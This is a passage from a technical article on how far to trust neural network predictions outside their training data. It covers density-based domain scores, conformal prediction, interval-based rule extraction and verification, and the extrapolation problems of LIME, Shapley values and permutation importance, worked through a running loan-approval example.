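d = 1 − (density at the new input) / (highest density at any training input)

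The score is 0 where training data are densest and 1 where the estimated density is zero. The researchers used four data sets on metals and superconductors, with 312 to 6,252 cases each, and one artificial data set. They tested four types of model on each data set, making 20 combinations: random forests, and ensembles of neural networks, of support vector machines and of linear regressions.

They held out both random fifths of the data and whole clusters, then sorted the held-out cases by d into ten bins. A bin counted as inside the domain if the model's root-mean-square error there was lower than the error from always predicting the training average. This limit is lenient, and most users would want a stricter one.

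In 16 of the 20 combinations, including all five with neural networks, a single cut-off separated all the good bins from all the bad ones. But Schultz and colleagues chose each cut-off to get the best score on those same bins, and they warn that this can overfit.

Individual cases were harder to classify than bins. In seven combinations, the best-scoring cut-off accepted almost every case. The score combines the share of accepted cases that are accurate with the share of accurate cases that are accepted, so a cut-off that accepts everything can score fairly well. For the neural networks on superconductors, one of the seven, such a cut-off scored 0.72 out of 1 because 57 percent of the cases were accurate enough anyway.

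Lowering the cut-off can keep errors within a tighter limit, unless the model is too inaccurate even on familiar inputs. For random forests on the artificial data, reducing the permitted error to a quarter of its original size lowered the cut-off from 1.00 to 0.74, and 97 percent of the accepted cases met the new limit. When the permitted error was reduced to a hundredth of its original size, only 19 percent did.

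Schultz and colleagues describe four ways the method can fail:

- The model has learned nothing useful, so it has no domain. They showed this by shuffling the answers.
- The model's estimates of its own error are poor, so no cut-off can separate good estimates from bad ones.
- The clusters are too similar, so the held-out cases include none that are difficult.
- The inputs are too numerous for a good density estimate. In one test, the score was about 0.09 lower with larger sets of inputs, up to 1,000, than with 25 or 50.

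Only the last of these is a fault in the density method itself. The second matters for neural networks, because d perfectly separated bins with good error estimates from bins with bad ones for only one of the five neural-network ensembles.

Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions*, applied the method to random forests for 33 properties. For 30 of them, the method classified more than 80 percent of held-out cases correctly. They then screened 19 million possible catalysts, and the domain check for chemical stability removed about half. Without that check, 1.35 million materials would have passed as stable, including 517,000 outside the domain. The thermal expansion model had only 137 training cases, and only 177 of the 12,530 materials remaining at that stage were inside its domain.

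*Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (Meng, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used a cut-off of 0.97 in a search for surfaces that hold their electrons unusually weakly or strongly. The team checked promising candidates with quantum-mechanical calculations, but only after removing those outside the domain, so the checks cannot show whether the rejected predictions were less accurate.

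### Which score follows the error best

Density is only one possible score. Khurshid and colleagues compared eleven scores on five public data sets, covering house prices in Boston and California, the energy efficiency of buildings, the age of abalone (a shellfish), and the quality of red wine. They applied the scores to what they count as seven regression models, ranging from linear regression to a neural network.

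For each score, they sorted the test cases from most to least familiar and accepted cases for as long as the running average error stayed below a threshold. A better score accepts more cases:

| Score | Average share accepted | Worst data set |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within an ensemble of the same model | 62% | California, 48% |
| Leverage | 48% | Energy, 27% |
| Distance to the 5th nearest neighbour | 46% | Energy, 30% |
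| Average distance to 5 neighbours | 46% | California, 33% |
| Uncertainty of a separate Bayesian neural network | 45% | Abalone, 26% |
| Uncertainty of a Gaussian process | 36% | California, 9% |
| Disagreement within a random forest | 30% | Abalone, 0% |
| Distance to the nearest neighbour | 25% | Abalone, 9% |
| Angle to 5 neighbours | 23% | California, 5% |
| Length of the average vector to 5 neighbours | 10% | Abalone, 1% |
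| Correlation between ensemble predictions | 5% | Energy, 1% |

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight, so running it repeatedly gives a spread of predictions. When Khurshid and colleagues used one both to make the predictions and to score them, the average share rose to 68 percent, although it was only 39 percent for Boston. They recommend either using a Bayesian network for both tasks or using an ensemble of the model that makes the predictions.

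I would not rely on that ranking far from the training data. Khurshid and colleagues used a single 70:30 split of each data set and did not hold out clusters or periods, so most test cases probably resembled the training data. Rocha and colleagues found that groups of networks could agree on wrong answers for inputs far from the training data. The running average has the same weakness as the 6.4 percent in the worked example, because many accurate predictions near the data can hide a few bad ones further out.

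### Ranges with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction gives a range of outputs instead of a judgment on whether to trust a single output. Suppose a second network predicts what percentage of a loan a customer will repay. The bank keeps 99 customers with known outcomes out of training as a calibration set. It computes the size of the network's error for each customer and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 12 percentage points, the range for a new applicant is the prediction plus or minus 12 points.

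This range has at least a 90 percent chance of containing the true answer if the new applicant is *exchangeable* with the calibration customers, meaning that every ordering of the 100 people is equally likely. By the same argument as for the 2/(N + 1) formula, the new applicant's error has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate ε, the bank uses the error in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

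Conformal prediction works with any kind of network, but the ranges are wide if the network predicts poorly. For a network that chooses between classes, the method gives a set of classes, which may include both "repays" and "defaults".

The guarantee is for average coverage across all applicants. Coverage could be 92 percent for the 95 percent of applicants who resemble past customers and 52 percent for the other 5 percent, and the average would still be 90 percent.

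Even average coverage can miss its target if new cases are not exchangeable with the calibration cases. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict kidney disease. Four met a 90 percent coverage target on test patients from the original data. On patient records from another source, coverage was between 21 and 25 percent for all five. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of COVID-19, coverage ranged from 83.6 to 99.9 percent in validation but from 12 to 100 percent in later use.

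Methods that correct for lost coverage usually make the predictions less precise. The COVID-19 study restored average coverage by adjusting the ranges as outcomes arrived, but this made the ranges substantially less informative. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, reduced the loss of coverage for image classifiers without needing labels for the new images, but their method produced larger sets of possible classes.

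### Using a domain check on the ranges

Hosni and colleagues asked whether a domain check can identify the cases where such ranges have become unreliable. A check is useful because the ranges may not widen enough to match the increase in error. In one example, random forests predicted how strongly compounds act on COX-2, an enzyme that some painkillers block. The typical error was 26 percent larger on a held-out group of unfamiliar clusters than on a random group, but the ranges were only 10 percent wider. Coverage was 69 percent on the random group and 61 percent on the unfamiliar one, against a target of 68 percent.

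Their domain check used only the compounds' structure. It compared a new compound's average distance to its three nearest training compounds with the same distances among the training compounds. A compound was outside the domain if the probability of a distance that large was at most 5 percent.

On 21 public data sets with held-out clusters, coverage was lower outside the domain than inside it about three-quarters of the time. Average coverage inside never reached 68 percent, though it came close in several data sets. The check did better on the agricultural company Syngenta's measurements of how compounds divide between an oily liquid and water. Average coverage inside the domain exceeded 68 percent in two of four later batches and nearly reached it in a third, while average coverage outside never exceeded 68 percent.

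The statistical evidence is weaker than this pattern suggests. On the public data sets, none of the differences in coverage was significant after correcting for the number of tests. In a group of toxicity data sets, where the models estimated probabilities rather than ranges, each test set had only 4 to 20 compounds outside the domain. Hosni and colleagues found no significant differences there either and attribute this to the small numbers, which are also the problem in band 4 of the worked example.

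These results are all for random forests, so a bank with a neural network would have to repeat the test. It could calculate coverage in each distance band, as it did for the error rate. If coverage drops in the outer bands, the bank should stop relying on the ranges there, as well as the predictions.

### Error that varies inside the limit

A single cut-off treats everyone inside it alike, even though their error rates can differ. In the invented example, suppose 60 of the 300 customers in band 2 are self-employed and account for 9 of the band's 18 errors. Their error rate is 15 percent, while the rate for the other 240 is under 4 percent, although all 300 are about equally far from the training data. The bank should therefore check important groups separately and report the error in each band along with the limit.

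A curve can also replace the bands. In *CaliPPer* (2026), the performance of models that predict what immune receptors bind to fell roughly exponentially with distance from the training data. *CaliPPer* fitted a curve to cases with known answers, then used it to predict performance on new data sets from their distances alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error of these predictions was 0.008 in one setting and 0.070 in a harder one. Each prediction covers a whole data set, so it would not distinguish the self-employed customers from the others in band 2.

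*GeoQ* (2026) goes further and estimates the likely size of the error for each input. The model that makes this estimate also learned from a limited set of cases, so the estimate can fail where those cases are sparse. *GeoQ* therefore adds its own cut-off, based on how far each calibration case is from the others, and treats the error estimate as unsupported for inputs beyond it.

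## Rules and guarantees that hold over a stated input range

To check whether a rule describes its network correctly, the bank needs only the network and a range for each input. If a calculation shows that every combination of values in those ranges leads to the same decision, the rule is true of the network within those ranges, though it can be false over wider ones.

### Decisions that missing inputs cannot change

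Levey (1992) wanted users to know when they had enough information to be sure of a network's decision, and described a method in *A neural network with expert system functionality*, a European patent application for HNC. Loan applications, for example, often have missing values. The network needs a number for every input, so the software usually fills in the average. Levey also assumes a range for each missing value, which the user can set to the input's minimum and maximum or to its mean plus or minus a chosen number of standard deviations.

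The method then works out the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could have. A unit's weighted total is lowest when every value with a positive weight w is as low as possible and every value with a negative weight is as high as possible:

lowest total = bias + Σ w·low (where w is positive) + Σ w·high (where w is negative)

A unit's total is highest when each input with a positive weight is at the top of its range and each input with a negative weight is at the bottom. It is lowest when these are swapped. If the unit's nonlinear function never decreases, applying it to the lowest and highest totals gives the lowest and highest outputs. These become the input ranges for the next layer, and so on up to the final output. Researchers now call this interval propagation.

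Suppose the network approves a loan when its output is above a threshold. If the lowest possible output is above that threshold, no allowed value of the missing inputs could change the decision. Levey calls such a decision a conclusion, and any other decision tentative.

The patent application illustrates this with the thirteen-input loan network mentioned earlier, which has three hidden units (the units between inputs and output) and one output. One test applicant was 40 years old, had lived at the same address for 23 years and had no overdue accounts. The number of store credit cards and the time in the current job were missing. The known values were still enough to conclude that the network would approve the loan, and the applicant did repay it.

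When Levey kept only the eight values from a credit report, the approval became tentative, with a "certainty" of 47.4 percent. This figure measures how far the lowest possible output lies along the way from the bottom of the output scale to the threshold. It is not a probability, because the calculation ignores how likely the possible missing values are.

A conclusion about an incomplete application also depends on the missing values lying within their assumed ranges, which the bank cannot check. Some applicants may leave out their debt share because it is unusually high.

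### The same rule over two ranges

The loan network with two inputs shows how much the assumed range matters. Let x₁ be the credit history and x₂ the debt share, and suppose that training produced this network:

y = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5·x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − 0.4), approve if y > 0.4

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. An applicant has a credit history of 0.8, or 24 years, and has left the debt share blank. Interval propagation gives these bounds for the range of past customers' debt shares and for the full range:

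| Quantity | Debt share from 0 to 0.5 | Debt share from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(0.8 − 0.5·x₂) | 0.55 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| ReLU(x₂ − 0.4) | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.6 |
| y | 0.45 to 0.8 | −0.3 to 0.8 |

The lowest y is the lowest value in the first row minus the highest in the second. For past customers' debt shares, this minimum is 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45, which is above 0.4, so the rule "a credit history of 0.8 suffices for approval" holds for every debt share from 0 to 0.5.

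Over the full range, the lower bound on y is −0.3, which neither proves nor disproves the rule, because interval propagation can give bounds wider than the outputs the network really produces. But a single counterexample is enough to disprove the rule, and there is one at a debt share of 0.7. The first term is then 0.45 and the second is 0.3, so y is 0.15 and the network refuses the loan.

For this applicant, y equals 1.2 − 1.5·x₂ once the debt share is above 0.4, so the rule stops being true at a debt share of about 0.53. More generally, any credit history above 0.75 is enough if debt shares go no higher than 0.5, but if they can reach 1, even the maximum history of 1 isn't enough, because y can fall to −0.1.

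The choice of r can decide whether there is a rule at all. Suppose past debt shares have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With r = 2, the assumed range ends at 0.45, the lowest y is 0.525, and the rule holds. With r = 3, the range ends at 0.55, the lowest y is 0.375, and it doesn't. (That range also starts at −0.05, which is impossible for a debt share.)

A range that is too wide or too narrow therefore causes problems. If a clerk's typing mistake stretches the range to 45, the bank loses a rule that is true of its real customers. If the range is too narrow, the bank gets a rule that is false for some of the people it will score.

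The simplest protection is to write the assumed input range into the rule, as in "If credit history is above 0.75 and debt share is between 0 and 0.5, approve." A loan officer can then see that the rule doesn't cover an applicant with a debt share of 0.7.

### From sufficient inputs to rules

After reaching a conclusion, Levey looks for a smaller set of the applicant's values that is enough to support it. The method treats each known input in turn as missing and records how much this weakens the conclusion. (The next section covers scores for single inputs.) The method then removes inputs one at a time, starting with the least important, until the conclusion fails. The inputs still needed at that point are the "minimal premises".

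For the sample applicant, the method could remove only one of the eleven known values, the 25 months that the credit agency had kept a file. The search stops at the first failure, so it can miss a smaller set of inputs. An input's importance can change once other inputs are missing.

The same idea can produce rules without any particular applicant. For each numerical input, the software tries a low value a quarter of the way along the range, the mean as a medium value, a high value three-quarters of the way along, and no value at all. Thirteen inputs give 4¹³ combinations, or about 67 million, although the search can stop along any path as soon as it reaches a conclusion. The software keeps a combination only if every value in it is necessary. One rule for the loan network was:

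- new accounts, accounts now 30 days overdue, and the percentage of accounts ever 60 days overdue are all low
- the number of active accounts is medium
- the number of bank cards and the time in the current job are high
- conclusion: approve

According to Levey, an applicant with these six values is sure of approval regardless of the other seven inputs, but this is true only if those seven lie within their assumed ranges. If each range runs from the lowest to the highest value among 1,000 past customers, and new applicants come from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of the seven falls outside its range is at most 14/1,001, or 1.4 percent.

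The software tests only one low and one high value for each input, so the words "low" and "high" also cover fewer values than they seem to. In the two-input network, a high credit history is 0.75. With debt shares up to 0.5, the lowest y is exactly 0.4, which just misses approval. The search would therefore find no rule about credit history alone, even though every history above 0.75 is enough for approval.

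### Proving rules, sampling them and reading them off the data

Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1994), proves rules stating that every input in a box, defined by intervals of values, belongs to a given class. To prove a rule, validity interval analysis starts by assuming the rule is false. It gives the inputs the ranges in the rule, the output the range that would break the rule, and every other unit its widest possible range.

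Linear programming then narrows each range as far as the others allow, working forwards from the inputs and backwards from the output. If the ranges contradict each other, no input in the box can break the rule, so the rule is proved. In the two-input network, suppose the history is 0.8, the debt share is between 0 and 0.5, and y is at most 0.4. The ranges of the two hidden units force y to be at least 0.45, so y cannot be at most 0.4.

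If no contradiction appears, the rule may be true or false. Corbett-Clark (1998) notes in *Explanation from Neural Networks* that the method rejects every false rule but may also reject some true ones. Thrun attributes this to linear programming handling each layer of weights separately, which makes the ranges wider than necessary.

Thrun finds rules by starting with a single input and gradually enlarging the box around it for as long as the proof succeeds. One test used a small network trained on 8,192 examples to predict the position of the tip of a five-joint robot arm. The rules described which joint angles kept the arm clear of the table it stood on. One rule only set upper limits on two of the angles, and it covered 17.1 percent of the possible joint positions by volume.

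Covering the rest was much harder. The first 100 rules covered 47.8 percent of the positions, and the first 10,000 covered 84.4 percent. Boxes have sides parallel to the axes, so they fit a slanted or curved boundary badly. For example, for debt shares up to 0.4, the two-input network approves when the credit history is above 0.4 + 0.5·x₂. If n boxes of equal width cover the approved side of this line, they leave out an area of 0.04/n. Halving this uncovered area therefore takes twice as many rules, and the number of rules grows faster with more inputs.

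The robot arm's joints have a limited range of motion, so a box can include every position the arm can reach, but no comparable limit keeps a bank applicant's debt share below 0.5.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree to imitate a network. TREPAN samples the network's behaviour but does not prove anything about it. It considers at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each split, so it usually has to generate extra ones and classify them with the network. It draws each feature's value from a model of that feature's distribution in the training data, and the generated input must satisfy the conditions higher up the tree.

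TREPAN ends a branch once there is 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of the inputs reaching that point belong to one class. If all the sampled inputs are in the same class, 59 are enough, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. On four data sets, the trees' classifications matched the networks' on 85.7 to 95.9 percent of held-out cases.

For the bank, TREPAN would draw almost no debt shares above 0.5. It could therefore produce a branch that approves anyone with a credit history above 0.75, with no sign that this rule fails at a debt share of 0.7. It also draws each value separately, so it may base a branch on customers who are very unlikely to exist, such as people with very high incomes and very low spending.

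*Reverse Engineering the Neural Networks for Rule Extraction in Classification Problems* (Augasta and Kathirvalavakumar, 2012) presents RxREN, a method that builds rules from ranges in the data. RxREN first discards inputs the network doesn't need. It then removes each remaining input in turn and finds the examples that the network now gets wrong. For each class, the lowest and highest values of the removed input among those examples become conditions in the rules. A later method, ERENNR, finds the data ranges that go with each hidden unit's output, combines the hidden units' outputs into rules for each class, and repeats the process for rules that need refining.

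Ranges that come from examples don't guarantee what the network does between the examples. Suppose approved customers had credit histories from 0.45 to 1 and debt shares from 0 to 0.5, and the bank turned these two ranges into a rule for approval. An applicant with a history of 0.5 and a debt share of 0.45 satisfies the rule, but y is only 0.225, so the network refuses. The customers with short histories were approved because their debts were low, but the rule checks history and debt separately.

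The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Where the ranges come in | What it establishes about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Levey | As limits on the missing inputs | The decision is the same for every value within the limits |
| Thrun | As the sides of each rule's box | The class is the same everywhere in the box |
| Craven and Shavlik | Through the model that supplies sampled inputs | The class is probably the same for most inputs drawn from that model |
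| RxREN and ERENNR | As conditions taken from examples | The rule agrees with the network on the examples checked, to a measured degree |

### Sufficient inputs depend on the box

Today's verification software handles the same kind of problem as validity interval analysis. It takes a network, a box of inputs and a property of the output, and either proves that the property holds throughout the box, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

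*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) shows that such software can also find the inputs that suffice for a decision. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) gives the usual definition of an *abductive explanation* as a minimal set of a case's input values that guarantees the network's class, however the other inputs vary within stated limits. A program finds this set by freeing the inputs one at a time. If the verifier proves that the decision cannot change, the input stays free; otherwise the program fixes it again and moves on to the next. Unlike the search for minimal premises, this search continues after a failure, so every input in the final set is necessary.

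The stated limits differ between methods. *FAME* (2026) lets the inputs vary within a region around the case, while *Slice and Explain* (2026) starts from the bounds of the whole input domain and divides it into slices. The choice can change the explanation completely. Take an applicant to the two-input network with a credit history of 0.8 and a debt share of 0.3:

| Values the free inputs may take | Minimal set of inputs that suffices |
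|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of the applicant's values | None, since approval is certain anyway |
| Within 0.2 of the applicant's values | Either credit history or debt share |
| History from 0 to 1, debt share from 0 to 0.5 | Credit history |
| History from 0 to 1, debt share from 0 to 1 | Credit history and debt share together |

The network, the applicant and the decision are the same in every row. A customer who asks why the bank approved the loan could get any of these answers, and each would be correct for its box. The second row also shows that one case can have several minimal explanations. The order in which the program frees the inputs determines which one it returns.

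### What a formal proof covers

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 verification programs on thousands of problems. One group of problems used 32 networks with two inputs and between 17,000 and 67 million parameters. The programs had to determine whether the output stayed on the required side of a given number whenever both inputs were between −2 and 2. Several programs settled all 32 cases, proving that it did in 20 and finding counterexamples in the other 12.

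These networks are easier to verify than their size suggests, because they have only two inputs and a special structure that leaves many of their weights at zero. The competition also included an image network with 138 million constants and about 150,000 inputs. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of that network, but each box contained only altered versions of a single picture. The program settled 38 of 60 problems about image networks within the time limit, in a set that the organisers had chosen to include very difficult cases.

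The reliability of a proof also depends on the software that produces it. In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while another strong program, NeuralSAT, gave 94. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its numbers, so results very close to a threshold can differ.

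A proof covers only the input range given to the verifier, and the verifier cannot check whether that range matches the bank's applicants. A proof for debt shares up to 0.5 does not cover applicants with higher shares. If the bank switches from calculating debt share with income before tax to income after tax, the proof stays correct, but a debt share of 0.45 then describes a different financial position.

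A wider box doesn't solve the problem, because a rule can be true of the network even where no training data support its decisions. Corbett-Clark calls the boundary between classes meaningless in regions without data, so even though the bank can prove where the boundary lies there, the proof wouldn't justify making a loan.

In *Reliable estimation of a neural network's domain of validity*, Adam, Karras and colleagues (2015) use interval analysis to work back from a network's outputs to the inputs that produce them. They present this as a way to estimate the domain of validity, but a calculation on the network alone cannot show how accurate its outputs are.

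### Why correlated inputs make the bounds loose

A box allows all the inputs to take their worst values at the same time, even if they never do so in reality. For example, one 40-year-old applicant's time in the current job was missing. If the longest time in the training data was 40 years, the calculation has to allow for the applicant having held the job since birth. Impossible combinations can only widen the bounds, so they may prevent the bank from proving a rule that is true of real applicants, but they cannot make a false rule look true.

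Suppose a stricter bank had the same two-input network but had never lent to anyone whose debt share was more than half their credit history score. It wants to know whether a history of at least 0.6 is enough for approval. Over the box with history from 0.6 to 1 and debt share from 0 to 0.5, the lowest y is 0.6 − 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.25, so the rule does not hold over that box. But that value occurs at a history of 0.6 and a debt share of 0.5, and none of the bank's borrowers with that history had a debt share above 0.3. Among the combinations the bank had accepted, the lowest y is 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45, and the network approves all of them.

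The same problem may affect language data. Ladner and colleagues include 1,080 tests of small networks that classify sentences. To make the boxes, researchers reworded each sentence in many ways, turned each version into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing all the versions. The best programs proved that the network gave the right class throughout the box in 418 tests and found counterexamples in the other 662. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

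Interval propagation adds some looseness of its own, because it treats a network's units as if they could vary independently. For example, suppose a network computes

z = ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − 0.4)

for x₂ from 0 to 1. The first unit ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.6, so the bounds on z are −0.6 and 1. In fact, z rises from 0 to 0.4 and then stays there. A value of −0.6 would require x₂ to be 0 in the first unit and 1 in the second. The network for credit history and debt share avoided this only because both of its terms are at their worst at the same debt share.

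The strongest verifiers reduce this looseness by passing formulas through the network instead of just numbers, and by dividing the problem into cases. If x₂ is at most 0.4, the second unit is zero and z equals x₂. If x₂ is above 0.4, z equals x₂ − (x₂ − 0.4), which is 0.4. Together, the two cases give the true range, 0 to 0.4. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) speeds up this kind of search by using the condition that defines each case to shrink the input box. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units, which is one reason verifiers run out of time on some problems.

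Dividing the problem into cases still leaves impossible applicants in the box. To exclude them, the bank has to specify to the verifier how the inputs are related. It can use a linear condition such as "debt share is at most half of credit history", and Thrun notes that validity interval analysis can already prove rules with conditions of this form. The rule then holds only for applicants who meet the condition, so the bank's software has to check the condition as well as the ranges.

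Most correlations are less exact than this bank's lending policy, so the bank has to decide how much variation to allow. In the earlier example, standardised income and spending had a correlation of 0.9, so their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.45. If the inputs are jointly normal, requiring the difference to be between −1.34 and 1.34 keeps about 99.7 percent of customers. This requirement excludes the applicant at (2, −2), whose difference is 4.

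## Explanations made by changing the inputs

Impossible combinations of inputs can make attribution scores misleading, although they cannot make a false rule look true. Two popular methods, LIME and Shapley values, change some of a case's inputs and record how the network's output changes. Many of the altered cases are unlike any in the training data, so the scores can depend on how the network extrapolates.

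### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It explains one prediction by fitting a simple formula to the network's outputs around that case. To explain the score of one loan applicant, the software:

1. makes thousands of altered copies of the applicant by changing the inputs at random
2. runs the network on each copy
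3. gives more weight to copies that are closer to the applicant
4. fits a weighted sum of the inputs, often only a few of them, to the network's outputs
5. reports the coefficients as the scores.

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used 5,000 copies per explanation for a model that predicts income from 12 inputs. LIME changes each input separately, so a copy can combine a high income with very low spending even if the two rise and fall together in the training data.

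### Shapley values

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in earnings on joining. Because the order can matter, a member's Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders. In an attribution, the members are the inputs and the earnings are the network's output:

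φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

S is the set of inputs that come before input i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are available. The scores for a case add up to the difference between its output and the average output.

To estimate v(S), the software usually fills in the missing inputs with values from a training case, runs the network on the mixture, and averages the outputs over many training cases. KernelSHAP, a common program for this, saves time by sampling the sets S. With Patel's settings of 1,500 sets and 40 training cases, the software still ran the network on 60,000 inputs, called queries, for each explanation.

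The software borrows only real values, so if the applicant is inside the box of training ranges, every query is too. But a query can combine these values in a new way. Suppose an applicant has ten years of credit history and a debt share of 0.48, and the software replaces the ten years with a newcomer's 0. The loan officers never accepted a newcomer with a debt share above 0.3, so this query lies outside the convex hull.

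### Two functions that agree on all the data

A small example shows how much such queries can matter. Suppose x₁ always equals x₂ in the training data, and both have a mean of 0. They might be the same income, copied once from a pay slip and once from a bank statement. Two networks compute these functions:

f = x₁

g = x₁ + 5(x₁ − x₂)

The difference x₁ − x₂ is 0 in every training case, so f and g give the same output for all of them. At (1, 1), both give 1. To find the Shapley values there, the software needs the output with neither input available, with each one alone, and with both:

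| Available inputs | f, missing input borrowed from any case | g, missing input borrowed from any case | f or g, missing input borrowed from a matching case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | −5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A missing input to g can be filled with values borrowed from any case. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is missing, the borrowed values of x₂ average 0, so the output averages 6. When x₂ is 1 and x₁ is missing, the borrowed values of x₁ average 0, so the output averages −5. Adding x₁ first raises the average output from 0 to 6, and adding it second raises it from −5 to 1. Both increases are 6, so the Shapley value of x₁ is 6. The same calculation gives −5 for x₂. For f, the Shapley values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

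The alternative is to take the missing inputs only from cases that match the available ones, which gives conditional values. Every case with x₁ = 1 also has x₂ = 1, so the first input added raises the output to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each input gets 0.5 for both f and g.

We cannot tell from the training data which of these explanations is right. Used as weights, the scores (1, 0), (6, −5) and (0.5, 0.5) all give the output t when both inputs equal t. They give different outputs only for inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur.

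### Shuffling an input forces extrapolation

Hooker and Mentch studied permutation importance in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019) and found that real networks differ in much the same way away from the training data. Zhou joined them for a later version, *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*. Permutation importance scores an input over a whole data set by shuffling its values among the cases and measuring how much the model's error rises. If one input is a person's sex and another is pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy values produces records of pregnant men.

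In the example, suppose the right answer is x₁ and both inputs have a variance of 1. Shuffling x₁ raises the mean squared error by 2 for f and by 72 for g. Shuffling x₂ raises it by 0 for f and by 50 for g.

Hooker and Mentch generated data from a known linear rule with ten inputs, then trained small neural networks, random forests and linear models on sets of 2,000 cases. When the inputs were independent, the importance rankings were correct for all three types of model. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the rankings for the networks and forests placed both above three others that mattered just as much, and often above one that mattered more. The rankings for the linear models were still correct, because these models extended the true straight line into regions without training data.

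To see why the networks failed, Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data with two correlated inputs, only one of which affected the answer. The networks' predictions differed more from each other the farther a case was from the data. Many of the shuffled cases fell where these differences were large, so shuffling even an irrelevant input could change the predictions.

Hooker and Mentch tested several alternatives. One draws an input's new values from those that are plausible given the case's other inputs, and another removes an input and trains a new model without it. The methods' rankings agreed, but they give correlated inputs low scores because each can stand in for the other. In the example, removing either x₁ or x₂ doesn't reduce accuracy if the other remains, so both get a score of zero. They therefore suggest also removing correlated inputs together.

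They also thought that methods which stay close to each case, such as LIME, avoid extrapolation, but this is not true when inputs are almost perfectly correlated. In the example, any change to x₁ alone, however small, moves the case outside the data, and LIME would give g slopes of 6 and −5 if it kept both inputs.

### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute over whether explanations should be "true to the model" or "true to the data" is about how to fill in missing inputs. Filling them in with values from any case gives scores that are true to the model, while using values conditional on the known inputs gives scores that are true to the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on what the explanation is for, and they tested a case that suits each approach.

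For the first, they trained a simple model to predict defaults on a large set of real loans. They ranked each applicant's inputs by score, then set up to ten of them to their averages, starting at the top. The predicted risk fell much further with the ranking that was true to the model. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model an input's score is exactly the change in output from setting that input alone to its average.

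Even so, the experiment makes a good case for this kind of score. An applicant who wants to know how the bank's model works should not be told that an input matters if the model ignores it. Conditional values can give credit to such an input, as they do in f, where x₂ has no effect but gets 0.5. Chen and colleagues found that body mass index received credit in a mortality model that did not use it, because it is correlated with other inputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend independent replacement on causal grounds, because removing an input from a model is an intervention rather than an observation.

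Unlike (0.5, 0.5), the scores (6, −5) also show that g will be off by five times the gap between the two income fields if they ever stop matching, for example because a clerk mistypes one.

The second test used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, then trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values found more of the 40 than independent replacement did. A biologist looking for causes would rather see the whole group than the one gene a model picked. But a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes did about as well with independent replacement. Training that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

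Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make a stronger case for staying on the data. They object that independent replacement does not properly reveal how a network works either, because it averages over regions where training never controlled the network's behaviour. Conditional values are the same for any two models that agree on the data. Frye and colleagues compared a network that predicts income from census data with a version they trained further to depend less on sex. The two networks made the same predictions for 98.5 percent of the data. Independent replacement gave sex a score of zero in the second network, while conditional values explained both networks similarly. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can be deliberately built so that its behaviour off the data makes explanations from independent replacement misleading.

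Frye and colleagues also ran a test with a known right answer. They generated cases with 20 inputs each. The inputs normally agree, but in a few outliers the first five disagree with the rest. A tree-based detector identified every outlier. A correct explanation should give those five inputs the highest scores, but independent replacement failed in a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two-thirds with the most. The mixtures it created were also outliers. Using conditional values led to far fewer mistakes, although the researchers knew the exact distribution of the data in this test.

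In practice, someone has to estimate that distribution. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does so with networks pretrained on tables, and calls conditional values the standard approach. But recent releases of common software mostly default to independent replacement, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Users may also prefer independent replacement, since analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) gave the highest rating for clarity to a version that draws every missing input separately, which produces even more impossible cases.

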